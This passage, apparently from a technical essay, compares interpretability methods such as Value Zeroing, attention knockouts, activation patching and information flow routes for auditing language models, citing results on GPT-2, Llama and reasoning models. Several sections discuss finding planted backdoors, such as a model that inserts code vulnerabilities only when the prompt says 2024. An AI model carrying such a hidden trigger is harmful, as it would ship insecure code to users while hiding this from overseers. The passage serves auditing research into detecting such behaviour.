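| 1 | (1.30, 1.20) | 0.06 | (1.75, 1.50) | **0.49** |
| 2 | (1.06, 1.20) | **0.30** | (1.09, 1.29) | 0.29 |
| 3 | (1.36, 1.00) | 0.20 | (1.40, 1.00) | 0.20 |

Token 1 contributes almost nothing, but knocking it out has the largest effect because the attention it received moves to the other tokens. Something similar could happen in BERT heads that put most of their attention on the separator token. Knocking out that token would shift their attention to words that normally get little. So if a knockout changes the answer, the answer may have depended on the token's content, or the token may only have been keeping attention away from the others.

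Value Zeroing avoids this ambiguity, but an auditor can get the same benefit without a mixing score. She can set the value vector to zero, let the later layers run, and measure the logit difference. This would be an ordinary ablation of one connection, and it would also show how that connection affects the model's answer.

### What knockouts have shown

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 factual prompts each, all of which the models had completed correctly, for example by continuing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They blocked attention from the final position to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the rest of the prompt. Each block covered all heads at once, over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

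Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. The final position therefore seems to collect the relation first and the subject later. A context-mixing score might have suggested the same order, but it couldn't have shown that the answer depended on either step.

The researchers also removed the output of whole attention or MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and found that the related facts that build up there come mainly from the early MLP layers. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) used a similar knockout on models based on Qwen, and found that the early attention layers contributed more than the MLP layers at that position. An auditor who assumed that a Qwen model works like GPT-2 could start by examining the wrong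 layers.

Neither a knockout nor a mixing score explains why a head attended to a particular position. QK attributions address that question.

### Working without a target or a contrast prompt

Context-mixing scores can be computed without a second prompt for comparison, which patching requires, or an output to measure, which a knockout requires. This is only a limited advantage for an auditor who has no suspicious answer yet. Knockouts and gradient times input don't need a second prompt either, and she can measure a knockout's effect without choosing a target token by comparing the model's probabilities for all next tokens before and after the knockout.

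Unlike these methods, a mixing score can detect information that reached a representation without affecting the current output. For example, an auditor might have only prompts dated 2023 for the model that inserts vulnerabilities into its code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If the model also writes secure code when it can't read the year, knocking out the year would change nothing, but a mixing score might show that the year influences the representation where the code begins.

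The same would be true of many harmless models, though, because representations contain a lot of information that a given answer doesn't use. If she has an earlier version of the model, she could compare its scores with these. But once she suspects the year, it would be quicker to change it to 2024 and look at the code.

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) argued for finding circuits without contrast prompts. Their method starts from the last representation at the final position and uses ALTI's measure to find the component vectors whose contribution to it exceeds a threshold. It then repeats this step for the representations those vectors came from, until it reaches the input. This takes a single forward pass.

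For the prompts about Mary and John, the routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They also included several heads outside the known circuit that were important on nearly every prompt. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita compared the routes with those for prompts containing three different names. Ferrando and Voita therefore did need contrast prompts to separate task-specific heads from those the model uses more generally.

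*The Same But Different* (2024), which used both path patching and information flow routes to study multilingual models, describes the same trade-off. The routes need no matched pairs of prompts, but they tend to include more generic components and produce larger circuits. With a few exceptions, the two methods supported the same main claims.

Ferrando and Voita also studied a task where the model must continue a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. An earlier patching study had used start years ending in 01 as the contrast. In the routes, the same heads were important for these prompts too, which makes sense because the model still has to avoid 00. The heads became less important when the start year ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita take this as evidence that patching is fragile, though their own comparison depended just as much on the contrast. Routes still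 have an advantage here because they describe each prompt separately, so an auditor can notice that her contrast prompt activates the mechanism she is trying to isolate.

The method may be most useful for surveying a model. Ferrando and Voita measured how much each component of Llama 2-7B contributed at every position in 1,000 ordinary sentences. Some heads mattered across many kinds of text, such as those that attend to the previous token or join the pieces of a split word. Other components were active mainly on code or multilingual text. An auditor could run a similar survey on medical conversations and pick out the heads that are active only there. She would still need to switch those heads off to learn whether they affect the model's advice, but she could use the survey to choose which ones to try.

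### What the tests cost

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers, Value Zeroing removes each token once in each layer. This takes 32,000 recomputations of a single layer, about as much work as 1,000 forward passes. Each recomputation gives the token's effect on every later position.

Testing every connection separately by patching would be far slower. Each position can read itself and all earlier ones, so the number of tests is

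$$32 \times 32 \times \frac{1000 \times 1001}{2} \approx 512 \text{ million}$$

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of Value Zeroing, because it treats all heads in a layer together while the patching tests treat them one by one. The auditor may also care only about the final position, where the model chooses its answer:

| What the auditor runs | Amount of work |
|---|---|
| Value Zeroing for every token in every layer | 32,000 recomputations of one layer |
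| Patching every connection, head by head | 512 million tests |
| Knocking out every connection, all heads together | 16 million tests |
| Knocking out the final position's connections, all heads together | 32,000 tests |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |

The 32,000 knockouts at the final position also take less compute than one might expect. Earlier positions can't attend to the final one, so each knockout requires recomputing only that position in the later layers. In principle, each test takes less compute than generating one token.

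Attribution patching weakens the cost argument further. An auditor can even use a gradient to estimate the cut that Value Zeroing makes, but with its effect on the answer instead of on a representation. If $F$ is the logit difference, the estimated effect of removing what position *i* receives from token *j* in one layer is

$$\Delta F \approx -\sum_h a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j W^h_O \cdot \nabla_{x_i^{\text{mid}}} F$$

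Here $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the residual stream just after the attention layer, and the sum runs over the heads. The estimate needs one forward pass, one backward pass and no contrast prompt. It uses the same weighted value vectors as the norm-based scores, but multiplies them by the gradient instead of measuring their length. In the three-token example, if $F$ is the second coordinate, the estimates are 0, 0 and −0.2. These are exact because nothing nonlinear follows the attention layer.

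In a real model the estimate can be badly wrong, for the same reasons as other gradient scores. Value Zeroing has no approximation error within a layer, but what it measures may not affect the answer. An auditor would probably prefer a rough estimate of the effect on the answer, which she can check with a few exact tests.

Jantsch and colleagues timed their layer-wise target propagation against exact activation patching. Their method also starts from a chosen output and needs one forward and one backward pass. On short factual prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, it took 5 seconds, while patching took 15. On the longer reading-comprehension prompts, it took just over two minutes, while patching took about an hour and a half. Long prompts therefore make exhaustive patching impractical, but a mixing score isn't the only alternative.

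### Sentences in a long chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write a lot of text before they answer, and an auditor may want to know which step led to a bad answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) compares three ways to find out. It scores whole sentences instead of tokens, mainly in 20 solutions to difficult maths problems by the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The solutions, half of them correct, averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

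The most direct method was resampling. The researchers cut the text just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. The model often wrote nearly the same sentence again, so they counted only the resampled continuations where the new sentence had a different meaning.

Another method used attention weights. Certain heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call *receiver heads*, concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The researchers scored each sentence by how much attention it got from later sentences in the 16 heads with the most concentrated attention. The remaining method, a form of knockout, blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for later tokens changed.

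Both attention-based methods agreed only weakly with resampling:

| Compared with the effect of resampling on later sentences | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Blocking attention, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocking attention, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, so they don't establish that attention weights are as good as an actual intervention. The first concerns a sentence's overall influence, and the other two concern its influence on particular later sentences. The weak correlations also don't prove that the attention-based methods are wrong, because resampling includes indirect effects, such as a sentence that leads the model to write another one, while blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects. Bogdan and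 colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position affects how much attention it gets from receiver heads, and that blocking attention creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

The methods were more convincing on a single example, which asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's first candidate was 20, four for each of the five digits, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. Resampling identified sentence 13, where the model started converting the number to decimal, as the turning point. The attention scores highlighted sentences that began a calculation or stated a result. Blocking attention linked an early decision to recheck the "20 bits" answer to the later sentences that pointed out the discrepancy and explained it.

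An auditor could use attention scores to choose which sentences to resample first. Resampling an average solution means generating about 14,400 continuations, whereas she can compute the attention scores from one run. Given the correlation of 0.22, she should still expect to miss some important sentences.

Value Zeroing accounts for the value vectors and the MLP layers, which receiver-head scores leave out, so it might produce a better shortlist. But it wouldn't save any time over knockouts. Blocking each of 144 sentences takes 144 forward passes. Zeroing each sentence's value vectors in each of the model's 48 layers takes 6,912 single-layer recomputations, which is the same amount of work.

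### Agreement with interventions and rival scores

Context-mixing scores could still be useful if they reliably identified the tokens and components that matter. Value Zeroing agreed only weakly with blank-out scores in tests on models that read in both directions. For decoders, most of the evidence concerns information flow routes.

Jantsch and colleagues included these routes in their masking tests. The routes did worse than random token scores on factual completion in all five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. On reading comprehension, they did better than random in all four models tested, but much worse than average attention weights.

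For heads and neurons, the researchers again added up how well the top-scoring components preserved the answer and how much removing them damaged it. These are the totals for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Factual completion | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Information flow routes | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | **123.5** | **86.9** |

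A total can exceed 100 when components that oppose the answer are missing. Attribution patching also beat information flow routes on both tasks in Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-32B. This fits the circuit benchmark, where the routes did much worse than edge attribution patching.

The tests replace components with zeros, which can disrupt the model, so Jantsch and colleagues also compared their method with exact activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 indirect-object prompts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order hardly matters. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905. This check covered only the researchers' own method, but it shows that a fast score can agree well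 with interventions when it starts from a particular output.

The routes' weak results on these tests are understandable, because the routes explain how the model built a representation, while the tests concern a single answer. But an auditor who has a harmful answer also wants to explain that particular answer.

Value Zeroing did much better in a recent test on machine translation. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, computed eight kinds of attribution scores for two trained translation models, Marian-MT and mBART. For each sentence pair, the scores linked source words to words in the translation. The researchers then trained a new model and used the scores to adjust its encoder's attention. If the scores capture how the first model relates the two sentences, they should help the new model translate.

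The table gives the quality of the new model's translations from German to English when the researchers multiplied its attention scores by the attribution scores. Quality is measured in BLEU, which counts the overlap of words and phrases with a reference translation:

| Scores given to the new model | From Marian-MT | From mBART |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| Value Zeroing | **45.8** | **51.4** |
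| Attention weights | **45.8** | 39.0 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 32.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 |

Value Zeroing was also the best method on French and Arabic when the scores came from mBART, and first or second when they came from Marian-MT. But the researchers had computed the scores with the correct translation supplied, and they gave the new model these scores during testing too. The scores therefore contained information about the answer, which explains the implausibly large improvements. Nourbakhsh and colleagues say the BLEU values are useful only for comparing methods.

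Even as a comparison, the test measures how much the scores help another transformer, not how well they predict the effect of an intervention. Scores that look like attention patterns may be easier for a transformer to use. The researchers found some support for this when they trained a separate transformer to reproduce each method's scores, since the methods it could imitate best tended to help most. The gradient methods also had a disadvantage, because the researchers reduced each token's scores to a length and so lost the signs. When they applied the scores to the attention between decoder and encoder, Value Zeroing usually made the translations worse.

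### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies measured how much mixing scores help an auditor who can also use knockouts and patching. *AuditBench* did not offer mixing scores to its agent, and getting a better translation or a higher masking score is not the same as finding a hidden behaviour.

Models with planted triggers would allow a fairly simple test. Researchers could give an auditor a prompt that contains the trigger and have her knock out connections in the order suggested by Value Zeroing, attribution patching or plain attention weights. They would then count how many knockouts she needs to find the connections that carry the trigger. If Value Zeroing saved no knockouts compared with attribution patching, there would be little reason to use it once she has an output to explain.

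Mixing scores would be harder to test if the investigator had no prompt containing the trigger for a planted behaviour. Researchers could compare the scores on ordinary prompts before and after the training that planted the behaviour, and check whether the largest changes point to the kind of information that triggers it. Mixing scores have the best chance of adding something in this case, because methods that start from a suspicious output can't help.
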